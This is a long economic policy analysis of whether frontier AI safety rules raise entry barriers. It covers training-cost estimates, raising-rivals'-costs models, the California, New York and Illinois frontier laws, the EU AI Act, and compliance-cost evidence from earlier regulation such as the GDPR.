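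Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars by dividing the number of operations by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent. With their ranges for rent and for how fully training uses the chips, 10^26 operations cost between $120 million and $560 million, or about $250 million at the midpoints. This estimate is rough because Anthropic uses several kinds of chip and the later stages of training use them less efficiently. But it agrees with the Epoch AI estimates up to July 2026 that Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*, where the most expensive known run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as a frontier run in 2023.

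A developer must pay for more than the final training run before it has anything to sell. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final runs of its released models in 2024, out of $5 billion of research compute. Most of the rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released.

The next table shows how a $2 million duty would change these fixed costs. The last two developers are hypothetical. The right-hand column applies the formula as if each row were a separate market in which every firm had the same costs.

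| Developer or project | Fixed cost before the duty | Increase | Fall in n + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research compute, 2024 | $5 billion | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| One run of 10^26 operations | $250 million | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Z.ai's research compute, year to June 2025 | $216 million | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Minimax's research compute, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Developer of mid-sized models | $20 million | 10% | 4.7% |
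| Developer of small models | $2 million | 100% | 29% |

A duty of this size would drive out few frontier developers. In a market with three identical firms, the third can break even until the fixed cost F is 56% above the lowest level that keeps a fourth firm out. If F is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, a duty that adds 1% to F has about a 3% chance of driving out the third firm. A duty that doubled F would certainly drive out at least one.

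The developers most at risk are those at the bottom of the table, who don't compete directly for the most demanding customers. Losing them could still weaken competition at the frontier later, because a company may build small models first and use the revenue and experience to attempt larger ones.

A much larger spending requirement could also exclude developers near the top of the industry. If a law required every developer to spend $540 million, the ceiling on Anthropic's safety research compute for half a year, only the richest companies could comply.

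Copying makes the fixed cost of a safety duty weigh more on followers. A company behind the frontier can skip many failed experiments by learning from publications and rumours, or by training its model on a leader's answers. Denain and Wu report Anthropic's statement that Minimax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. Minimax also put 22.6% of its research compute into final runs, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI, which is consistent with needing fewer experiments. However, Z.ai's share was only 12.3%, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern. If following is cheaper than leading, the same safety duty adds a larger percentage to a follower's costs.

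Training costs act as a barrier to entry only if new firms can't raise the money or find the chips. At least one leading firm, Anthropic, has been able to raise the money, and it was small not long ago. Its compute spending was an estimated $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concluded from Anthropic's expansion that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing power.

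Chips may be harder for a small firm to get. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these suppliers could put their own needs first. A start-up with smaller contracts would have even less assurance of supply. If a company can't secure a few hundred million dollars' worth of computing power, it can't enter the frontier market, whether or not it can afford a $2 million safety duty.

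### Gaining from a cost that every firm pays

A duty can sometimes raise an incumbent's profits, even though the incumbent has to pay too. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. The dominant firm sets the price, and the small firms sell until one more unit would cost them as much as it earns. If their costs go up, they sell less at any given price, so the dominant firm can charge more without losing sales. It gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

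With the dominant firm's sales unchanged, the price rises by

M / (1 + d / ((1 − s) × f))

Here M is the increase in what one more unit costs a fringe firm, and s is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1%, buyers cut their purchases by d% and the fringe expands its sales by f%.

Suppose a rule adds $1 to the fringe's cost per million tokens, the dominant firm has 60% of the market, d is 0.5 and f is 2. The price rises by about 62 cents, and the dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than that to its average cost. If buyers are more sensitive to price and d is 2, the price rises by only 29 cents, so the dominant firm is less likely to gain.

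Salop and Scheffman give a mandatory product standard as an example of raising rivals' costs, because it may exclude rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing. They compare this with selling below cost to drive rivals out, where the dominant firm loses money first and may never recover it. Raising rivals' costs brings profit at once, and they note in *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1987) that the rivals don't have to leave the market.

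In this model the price rises because the fringe's marginal cost rises. A purely fixed duty doesn't change marginal cost, so it can raise the price only by driving firms out. Hviid and Olczak show that this can also be profitable, and note that compliance costs typically don't depend on output. The earlier example, with a − c at 100 and b at 1, shows how this works when the number of firms must be a whole number. The textbook chapter *Cournot Industry Performance* gives the condition that the firms in the market can cover F but could not if one more entered.

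Suppose each firm's fixed cost, F, is 95. Nine firms each earn 100 before fixed costs and keep 5. A tenth firm would reduce each firm's earnings to 83, which is less than the fixed cost, so it stays out. Now a rule raises each firm's fixed cost by 6, to 101. Nine firms would still earn only 100 each, so one leaves. The remaining eight each earn 123 and keep 22, more than four times their previous profit. The price buyers pay rises by about 1.1 per unit.

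Hviid and Olczak prove that a firm gains in every Cournot model when the duty's fixed cost is just high enough to drive out one rival. Before the rule, each firm's profit is at most what it would lose if another firm entered, since otherwise another would already have entered. Afterwards, each surviving firm's profit equals what it gains from having one fewer rival, a larger amount than before. A surviving firm may gain even if the rule raises its fixed cost by more than its rivals', or if it is less efficient than the rival that leaves. By contrast, a firm typically can't gain from a rule that raises its variable costs as much as its rivals'.

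However, the remaining firms gain only if the duty is large enough to drive a rival out and small enough to leave them with more profit than before. In the example, a duty of 4 drives nobody out and cuts each firm's profit from 5 to 1. A duty of 25 drives out one firm but leaves the others with a profit of only 3. The firm that wants the rule must also be confident that it won't be the one to leave. In Hviid and Olczak's model, rivals take a firm's support for a costly rule as a sign that it means to stay. A large incumbent has a simpler reason to be confident, which is that the duty takes a smaller share of its earnings.

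An AI leader's potential gain also depends on how much its excluded rivals sell. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Even if those two took over all of the Chinese firms' customers at current prices, their combined revenue would grow by only about a tenth. They could gain more from higher prices, since cheap rivals limit what they can charge. The models show only that a firm can profit from such a rule, and it may do so without having asked for one.

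### When firms choose to outspend one another

The calculations so far take F as given, but frontier developers largely choose how much to spend on training. Hviid and Olczak contrast their approach with the economist John Sutton's work on the effects of escalating fixed costs. Sutton's 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* covers industries where firms spend heavily on advertising or research to make their products more attractive. He called these costs endogenous because competition among the firms determines their size.

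The formula above can illustrate his argument. If the number of customers quadruples, b falls to a quarter, because each extra unit is smaller relative to the market. With F still at 100, the market has room for 19 firms instead of nine. But a better product is also worth more in a larger market, so each firm has a reason to spend more on quality. If F quadruples too, the market still has room for only nine firms. Concentration can therefore stay high however large the market becomes, provided that fixed spending improves quality and enough customers will pay for it.

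AI partly fits this description. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion a year later, while its revenue rose from $1.2 billion to $16.3 billion. Spending escalated as the market grew, but much more slowly than the company's sales. The expense includes computing power used to answer customers, a variable cost that isn't part of Sutton's argument. The theory is also weaker where followers can copy quality cheaply, so a developer that spends billions to lead by a few months may not keep rivals out for long.

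Safety spending can become part of this race if buyers treat safety as part of quality. A leader could then spend more on safety to win customers, and its rivals would have to match that spending or lose sales. Salop and Scheffman describe a similar tactic with advertising and research, in which the most efficient firm starts a spending race because less efficient rivals must pay more to keep up. A safety leader could gain in the same way even if no law required the spending.

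If buyers don't value the safety work, a legal duty to do it only adds a cost on top of a growing training bill. In 2024, Epoch AI looked at 45 frontier models and found that training costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, a duty that costs 1% of the training bill today would cost 0.07% of it in three years, unless the duty grew too. Competition over quality would keep the number of frontier developers small with or without the duty.

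### Where the argument fails

The average-cost argument is weak when the cost of safety scales with use. If every developer must spend an extra 1% of computing power to check each answer, the percentage is the same for the largest and the smallest. Size can still help indirectly, because a large developer has more reason to fund research that makes the checks cheaper.

Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its filters for dangerous requests from 23.7% to about 1%. If a similar project cost $10 million, a developer would have to spend more than $44 million on answering requests before the saving covered the cost. Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on answering requests in 2025, so it could have saved about $610 million if every request had needed the filters. Minimax spent $38 million in nine months and would have saved less than $9 million, so it would have been better off keeping the inefficient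 filters unless it could use the method that Anthropic published.

The argument also assumes that every firm owes the same amount. A rule could instead require each developer to spend 6% of its research compute on safety, which would cost OpenAI far more than Minimax but take the same share of each budget. R Street suggests that lawmakers set clear liability standards for harm, because rules that require particular monitoring systems, reports and staff create fixed costs. Under liability, a firm's expected costs depend more on how much harm its products may do.

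Some duties exempt small firms by applying only above a threshold of training compute, revenue or headcount. Only larger firms then bear the fixed cost, which may help entrants catch up. An exempt start-up still has to plan for the duty if it expects to grow past the threshold, but by then it will have more revenue to pay for it.

Finally, a small firm doesn't have to do all its own safety work. If a testing company spends $2 million on a set of tests and sells them to 20 developers, it can break even by charging each $100,000. A published method may cost its users even less. A developer saves less on work it must repeat for each of its own models, such as interpreting the results and fixing problems.

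## Which developers AI rules cover and what compliance costs

Most AI companies fall outside the laws written for frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois apply theirs only to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A training run of that size costs between $120 million and $560 million at the chip rental prices Denain and Wu used. Small companies still have to follow other laws, on matters such as hiring and chatbots, and people who argue about compliance costs often apply figures from those laws to frontier safety.

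### The three state laws

*California SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. Any company that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a short report with each new model, including details such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. The company must tell the state about a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, within 15 days. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that its model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

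Companies above that threshold that also had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year are classed as large frontier developers and have extra duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments in each model report, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 alone was more than 30 times the $500 million threshold.

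California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. A start-up that trains a very large model before it has much revenue must still file reports, though it doesn't risk these fines if it fails to.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same two thresholds. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and large developers must also register every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what the legislature had first set, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amendment also replaced a test based on computing power with the $500 million revenue test. That change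 helps well-funded entrants, which may spend heavily on training long before they sell anything.

Illinois passed its law in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, identifies one major requirement that the other two states' rules lack. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor must have experience with frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer.

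| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Model reports, incident reports within 15 days; large developers also publish and follow a framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as California | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also register and pay fees | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
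| Illinois law, from 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Same as California | Similar to New York, plus an annual outside audit for large developers | Same as New York |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with more duties usually above 10^25 operations | Documentation and a copyright policy; the most capable models also need testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
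| US executive order, June 2026 | Developers of leading models that take part | Government access up to 30 days before release | None, because it is voluntary |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Companies that signed | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of 2026 | None, because it is voluntary |

A $1 million fine is about 16 minutes of revenue for Anthropic, at its average rate in the first half of 2026. For a company that has just passed $500 million in annual revenue, it is about 18 hours' worth. These fines are too small to threaten any company the laws cover, though a state lawsuit could do more damage to a developer's reputation.

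### Rules from Brussels and Washington

The EU AI Act covers smaller developers than the American rules do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). That much computing costs about $25 million at the midpoint of Denain and Wu's ranges. A developer can escape the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but low revenue does not exempt it.

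Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they built the models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-weight models can skip some of the documentation if their models don't pose systemic risk. Article 55 adds duties for providers of any model that poses systemic risk, including red-team testing and steps to reduce the risks found.

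The fines also work differently from those in the three states. The maximum is 3% of a year's revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be nearly $1 billion if its sales stayed at their level in the first half of 2026. For a company with less than €500 million in revenue, the maximum is €15 million, which is more than 3% of its revenue, so small companies can be fined a larger share of their revenue than large ones.

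The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU's 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. Companies use these systems for purposes such as hiring and credit decisions, so the delay mainly helps businesses that sell or use AI applications, many of them much smaller than the frontier developers.

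The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, the president issued an executive order titled Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security (Khan, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Under the order, the government can get access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the government created a licensing scheme in practice when it restricted new Anthropic and OpenAI models that month.

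Giving officials access costs a developer little money, but waiting for them may delay a release. At the rate of progress METR measured, the frontier's time horizon grows by about 20% in 30 days. A 30-day delay can hurt an entrant with only one model, which earns nothing until the release, more than an incumbent that can keep selling its older models.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies to the companies that signed it, whatever their revenue or computing power. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. All six could easily afford this work. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

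### The cost of publishing and the cost of safety work

The state laws mostly require developers to describe their safety work and then do what they described. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that no law yet in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

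Most of the cost is therefore not new for an incumbent. The California Legislature found that the major developers had published frameworks voluntarily before it made them compulsory. The law accepts a system card in place of a separate model report, so Anthropic can use its 319-page system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 if it contains the required information. The tests described in that document cost far more than publishing it, but Anthropic was running such tests before any state required a report.

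An entrant that becomes a large frontier developer without a framework must write one, set up a way to report incidents and create a channel for anonymous complaints from staff. Incumbents paid for much of this before the law took effect, so the same legal duties can add more to an entrant's costs than to an incumbent's, even if the two companies are the same size.

Compliance paperwork may cost large frontier developers only a small share of their revenue. R Street's example put three compliance specialists and their systems at $500,000 a year. At that rate, a developer that needed nine specialists would spend $1.5 million. If it also paid $1 million for the Illinois audit and $500,000 in state fees, the total would be $3 million. That is 0.6% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales and less than 0.01% for Anthropic. This estimate is rough because only the staff cost comes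 from a published figure, and the audit could cost much more. Even if the total were five times as high, it would be 3% of the smaller company's revenue.

The audit may be the hardest of these costs to control. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first, since financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. If developers compete for the same few auditors before the 2028 deadline, the price will rise, and the increase will burden the smallest covered companies most. The White House Accord adds to the demand for auditors a year before that deadline.

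How much testing and safeguard work the state laws enforce depends on what each developer has promised. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a company that promises extensive tests must keep paying for them or publicly change the framework and justify the change. A rival that promised less has less to comply with, so two companies of the same size can face very different costs under the same law. This also gives a cautious developer a reason to keep its framework vague.

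Several proposals would raise the cost of compliance. In November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a plan for baseline safety standards and mandatory outside oversight (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Developers might then have to run tests they had never done. At the federal level, the draft Great American AI Act would mostly repeat the duties that states impose (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

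Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would add requirements as a developer grows. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model. Large developers would also pay an outsider to certify that they follow their own frameworks. Only very large developers, which are best able to pay, would face the most expensive requirement, which is to have a licensed organisation judge whether their safety practices are good enough.

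### What published cost estimates measure

The figures cited most often in this debate concern other kinds of rules. A January 2026 commentary in Fortune collected several of these figures and argued that differing state laws were crushing start-ups.

The commentary's main example is PerceptIn, an autonomous-driving start-up that budgeted $10,000 for compliance but paid more than $344,000 per deployment, over twice what it spent on research and development. PerceptIn later went out of business. A company that puts vehicles on public roads has to follow rules that don't apply to a seller of text or code, and the commentary doesn't show how much of the cost came from differences between states. The example is good evidence that a small company can badly underestimate its compliance costs, but it is almost no help in judging SB 53, which wouldn't have covered PerceptIn unless it had trained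 a general-purpose model above the threshold.

The commentary also says compliance adds about 17% to the cost of an AI system, a figure it attributes to industry estimates. The same percentage appears in a 2021 study that the European Commission ordered while drafting the AI Act, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*. In that study, the figure applies to a company that builds a high-risk system and has none of the required practices in place. A company that already tests its products and keeps records would pay less, and one whose product isn't high-risk wouldn't pay this cost.

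The Commission's own estimate was lower. Its *Proposal for a Regulation Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. Together these are between 5% and 9% of the system's value. The estimate is an average per system, so it doesn't show the difficulty for a small company that sells only one or two. It also excludes what frontier developers must spend to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later.

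Fortune cites researchers at the Harvard Kennedy School who calculated that a 200% increase in fixed compliance costs would turn a start-up's operating margin from 13% to minus 7%. If revenue and other costs stay the same, that 20-point fall means the increase equals 20% of revenue. Since the increase is twice the original cost, the start-up must already have been spending 10% of its revenue on compliance, and would spend 30% afterwards. The calculation doesn't show how many start-ups spend that much or which law would triple their costs.

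The last figure, nearly $16,000 a year for a small business, is the cost of meeting California's privacy and cybersecurity requirements. That is a large expense for a company with $200,000 in revenue but a minor one for a company with $20 million. A business may face this cost because it handles personal data, whether or not it trains a model.

Fiscal analyses of state bills estimate what a law will cost the state, not what compliance will cost developers. In New York and Illinois, large developers will reimburse the state for the cost of running the law, so such an estimate would give their total fees but not what they spend on staff, auditors and lawyers. Any estimate may also quickly become outdated. *Automated Compliance* (2026) predicts that AI systems will take over some compliance tasks and make them cheaper, though it says regulation can still be costly.

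### What happens at the threshold

A coverage threshold spares new entrants, partly by design. The California Legislature wrote that it wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But compliance costs jump at the threshold. A company whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million goes from needing no framework to needing the full compliance programme the following year.

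A company's incentive to hold back its growth to avoid the step depends on the step's size. A developer that keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar of sales would need $10 million of extra sales to cover the $3 million programme from the earlier example. It would therefore gain from staying below the line only if it expected sales between $500 million and $510 million. Few fast-growing companies would end a year in that range, and one that did would probably pass it the next year.

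A more demanding law would change the result. If mandatory tests and outside oversight cost a developer $60 million a year, it would need $200 million in extra sales to pay for them. A company expecting up to $700 million in revenue might then prefer to limit its sales or delay some contracts until January. Complying with the present laws costs too little for this to matter much, but it will matter more if states begin to require particular safety measures.

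The step in compliance costs also gives a developer a reason to sell itself to a larger one that already has lawyers, auditors and reporting systems. Saving $3 million a year would hardly affect the decision for a company with revenue near $500 million. Duties that cost $60 million could lead the company to sell if it was already short of money. A start-up that has trained a frontier model but has little revenue has a reason not to sell. If a large company takes control of it, the start-up immediately counts as large too, because the laws add up the revenue of all companies under the same control.

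This rule on affiliates stops an incumbent from moving its research into a small subsidiary to escape the duties. *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, suggests that affiliates could include major investors. But the law defines affiliates by control, so an investor with a small stake and no power over the company shouldn't count. A start-up near the frontier may therefore prefer several minority investors to one controlling investor.

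Developers can avoid the computing threshold more easily than the revenue threshold. The Center for Data Innovation lists several ways, including distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). A company can also let its model reason for longer when it answers, which uses computing power after training. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so two equally dangerous models may fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

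Anthropic's disclosures suggest that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, are not legally frontier models, assuming the company counted computing operations as the state laws do. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway. An entrant that matched these models with the same amount of computing would have no obligations under any of the three state laws, whatever its revenue.

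Rising budgets, by contrast, bring more models over the compute threshold. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. The number of companies the laws cover will depend on whether developers use better methods to shrink training runs or to build more capable models. In the second case, companies well behind the leaders will gradually cross the threshold, though the $500 million test would still spare many of them from the most expensive duties.

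Whether the rules cover a developer can also depend on how it counts the computing power used in training. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn that unclear accounting rules invite companies to game the thresholds. They also want rules that don't discourage companies from reducing risk. The state laws count fine-tuning (extra training after the main run), which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests. A developer just below the threshold could in theory stay there by doing less safety training.

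California's legislature anticipated some of these problems. Its law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definitions. The department must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. The legislature also warned that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation, so an entrant can't assume that its exemption will last.

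### Whether differing state laws crush start-ups

The Fortune commentary makes a reasonable point about companies that sell the same product nationwide. A hiring tool may have to meet record-keeping and anti-bias rules in California, a separate impact assessment in Colorado and an independent bias audit in New York City. A three-person company has to understand all of these, and much of the work costs the same however few customers it has. The fixed-cost argument is strongest here, because each new state adds another fixed cost along with more sales.

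President Trump made the same argument in a December 2025 executive order, claiming that 50 different regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups (summarised in *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, UC Davis Graduate School of Management). *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also calls a patchwork of state rules costly and self-defeating, and argues that a federal AI law should replace them.

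Counting state AI laws exaggerates the compliance burden. Fortune reports that states introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and passed at least 145. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* uses a wider definition and counts 276 enacted bills, but these include budgets that pay for AI research and bans on using AI to make child sexual abuse material, neither of which obliges an ordinary start-up to hire a compliance officer. In a separate brief, the Institute for Family Studies (2026) concludes that state law is not the dire patchwork the administration describes. The institute has reason to defend state laws because it favours stronger protection for children and consumers, but its examples still show that the total is a poor measure of cost.

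The argument that developers face a patchwork of differing state laws is weakest for frontier safety. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* finds that the laws of California, New York and Illinois share their scope, definitions and core duties, and together form a coherent set of rules. Latham & Watkins tells clients who already comply in California and New York that they will need to make only modest changes for Illinois until its audit requirement begins. A developer that follows the 72-hour deadline for incident reports everywhere will also meet California's 15-day deadline. California's SB 53 also prevents the state's cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk.

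The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects large developers to apply the strictest common standard in every state because building separate versions of a model would cost more. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, too much for a developer to abandon. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. But new states could still add their own audits or tests, and compliance costs would rise if each one did.

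Federal law could remove some of the duplication. California and New York already let their agencies accept equivalent federal incident reports, and Illinois has a similar provision that also requires equivalent federal audits. But a federal law that replaced only the frontier rules would save money for a few very large companies and leave the small hiring company with the same three sets of rules. To help that company, Congress would have to override state laws on discrimination and privacy, which protect people from different harms and have different supporters.

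Fortune adds that Chinese companies benefit from one national set of rules. That may help them at home, but it doesn't exempt them from laws abroad. New York's law applies to frontier models that a company deploys in the state, wherever the company is based.

### How duties reach companies that build on others' models

A company that adapts someone else's model usually stays outside the frontier laws. California's definition covers a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A start-up that spends $50,000 fine-tuning a very large open-weight model has used only a tiny fraction of that amount of computing power. The Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is less clear, because it omits the wording about the developer's own use of computing power and counts the original training run toward the model's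 total. A regulator would have to stretch the meaning of training a frontier model to cover the start-up, but the start-up's lawyers might still want an answer in writing.

Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Few application companies come close to that threshold.

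Laws on how AI is used apply directly to companies that build on another developer's model. The Center for Data Innovation notes that state rules on discrimination and automated decisions apply to how people use a system, regardless of who built the underlying model. A start-up selling a hiring tool must test its own product to satisfy a bias audit, because its supplier's safety framework deals with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. California's rules on chatbots and children can also apply to a small company that has never trained a model.

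An impact assessment is easier for a start-up when its model supplier shares enough information. The EU AI Act requires model providers to give companies that build on their models technical information about capabilities and limits. The American frontier AI laws require a public list of intended uses and restrictions, which helps a start-up choose a model but may not be detailed enough for an impact assessment.

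Large developers also pass safety measures on to their customers through contracts. When Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, companies that had built products on those models had to accept this, explain it to their own customers or switch to another model, although no law on start-ups was involved. For a small company that depends on one supplier, a change in that supplier's terms can cost as much as a new regulation and come with less warning.

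## What happened to competition after rules in other industries

There is evidence from older industries that doesn't yet exist for AI. Economists have measured what firms of different sizes spend on compliance, how many firms or products disappeared after a new rule, and which companies gained customers. The results only partly support the idea that regulation favours large firms.

### Compliance costs across American employers

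Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated the share of payroll that American firms spend on complying with regulations. They scored 19,636 work tasks by how much each involves regulation, and used the results to score occupations. A compliance officer gets a high score, but part of a benefits manager's work also counts. They applied the scores to pay data for 2002 to 2014 from about 1.2 million workplaces.

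The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on regulatory work by the narrowest definition, and 3.33% by a broad one that includes tax compliance. The share rose with firm size up to around 500 employees and then fell. At the peak it was about 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest, so the largest firms' share was still about 25% higher than the smallest firms'.

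These figures contradict the common claim that small firms always bear the heaviest burden relative to their size, but they do show an advantage of scale above 500 employees. The peak stayed between 499 and 511 employees in comparisons of firms within the same industry and state, and in comparisons of the same firms over time. Firms that operated in several states spent more than single-state firms of the same size, which lends some support to complaints about a patchwork of state laws.

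Trebbi and colleagues found evidence for two causes. Many rules exempt small businesses or impose lighter requirements on them, so a firm takes on new duties as it grows. Larger firms can also afford specialists, who handle compliance more efficiently. Specialists' share of compliance spending is almost three times as high at firms with 5,000 employees as at firms with 50. The researchers found no sign that lighter enforcement explained small firms' low costs.

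The data cover only existing firms, so they exclude any company whose founder looked at the rules and gave up. The measure also leaves out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems. The barrier to entry could therefore be high even if the average burden on small firms is low.

Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards, in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, used nearly five decades of data on the number of federal restrictions on each industry and found that small firms seem to cope worse when the number grows. This can be true even if small firms spend less on average, since a new rule without an exemption may be expensive for them. But a count of restrictions gives a cheap form and a costly safety test the same weight, so it measures burden less well than payroll does.

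### Website suppliers after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. It limits how companies collect and share personal data, has few exemptions for small firms, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. Researchers have closely studied its effect on websites because they can use software to see which outside suppliers a site uses to sell advertising, count visitors or show videos.

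Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the suppliers used by more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018, before and after the GDPR deadline, connecting to each site as if from France. Websites dropped many suppliers at once and were more likely to keep the big ones.

| Change from before the GDPR | One week after the deadline | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
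| Use of all suppliers | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among all suppliers | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising suppliers | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising suppliers | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Most of the effect faded within about seven months, but part of it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators scrutinised most. Weak enforcement may help explain the recovery. Regulators repeatedly criticised the industry but did not fine any company in it until the end of 2020, so websites had little reason to stay cautious.

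The recovery is hard to interpret because websites' use of suppliers had been growing for more than a decade. Without the GDPR, that use might have been higher at the end of 2018 than before the deadline. Johnson and colleagues had no clean group of unaffected websites to estimate that growth from, and they put more weight on the sudden drop than on the later figures.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before the deadline and six months after it. They also found that concentration rose, but by much less. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index rose by 16 points, or 1.7%, from a base of 951. Google accounts for essentially all of this, because its market share rose from about 29.7% to 29.9%, which adds 16 points to the index when calculated from unrounded shares. Without Google, the index showed no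 clear change.

The number of websites using Google's services fell by more than 2%, but Google's share rose because its competitors lost more. Its share didn't rise everywhere.

| Service | Google's share before the GDPR | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring visitors | 39.4% | +1.4 |
| Advertising | 27.1% | +0.4 |
| Delivering content and code | 70.6% | −0.4 |
| Video and audio players | 75.8% | −1.1 |

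The 17% and 1.7% estimates measure different things. Johnson and colleagues got 17% by looking at what a visitor in the EU would receive in the week after the deadline, when the shock was greatest. Peukert and colleagues got 1.7% by averaging over six months, using a computer in California and a sample that included many less popular sites. The 17% figure is a better guide to the immediate reaction inside the EU, and the 1.7% figure to the effect on the worldwide market over several months.

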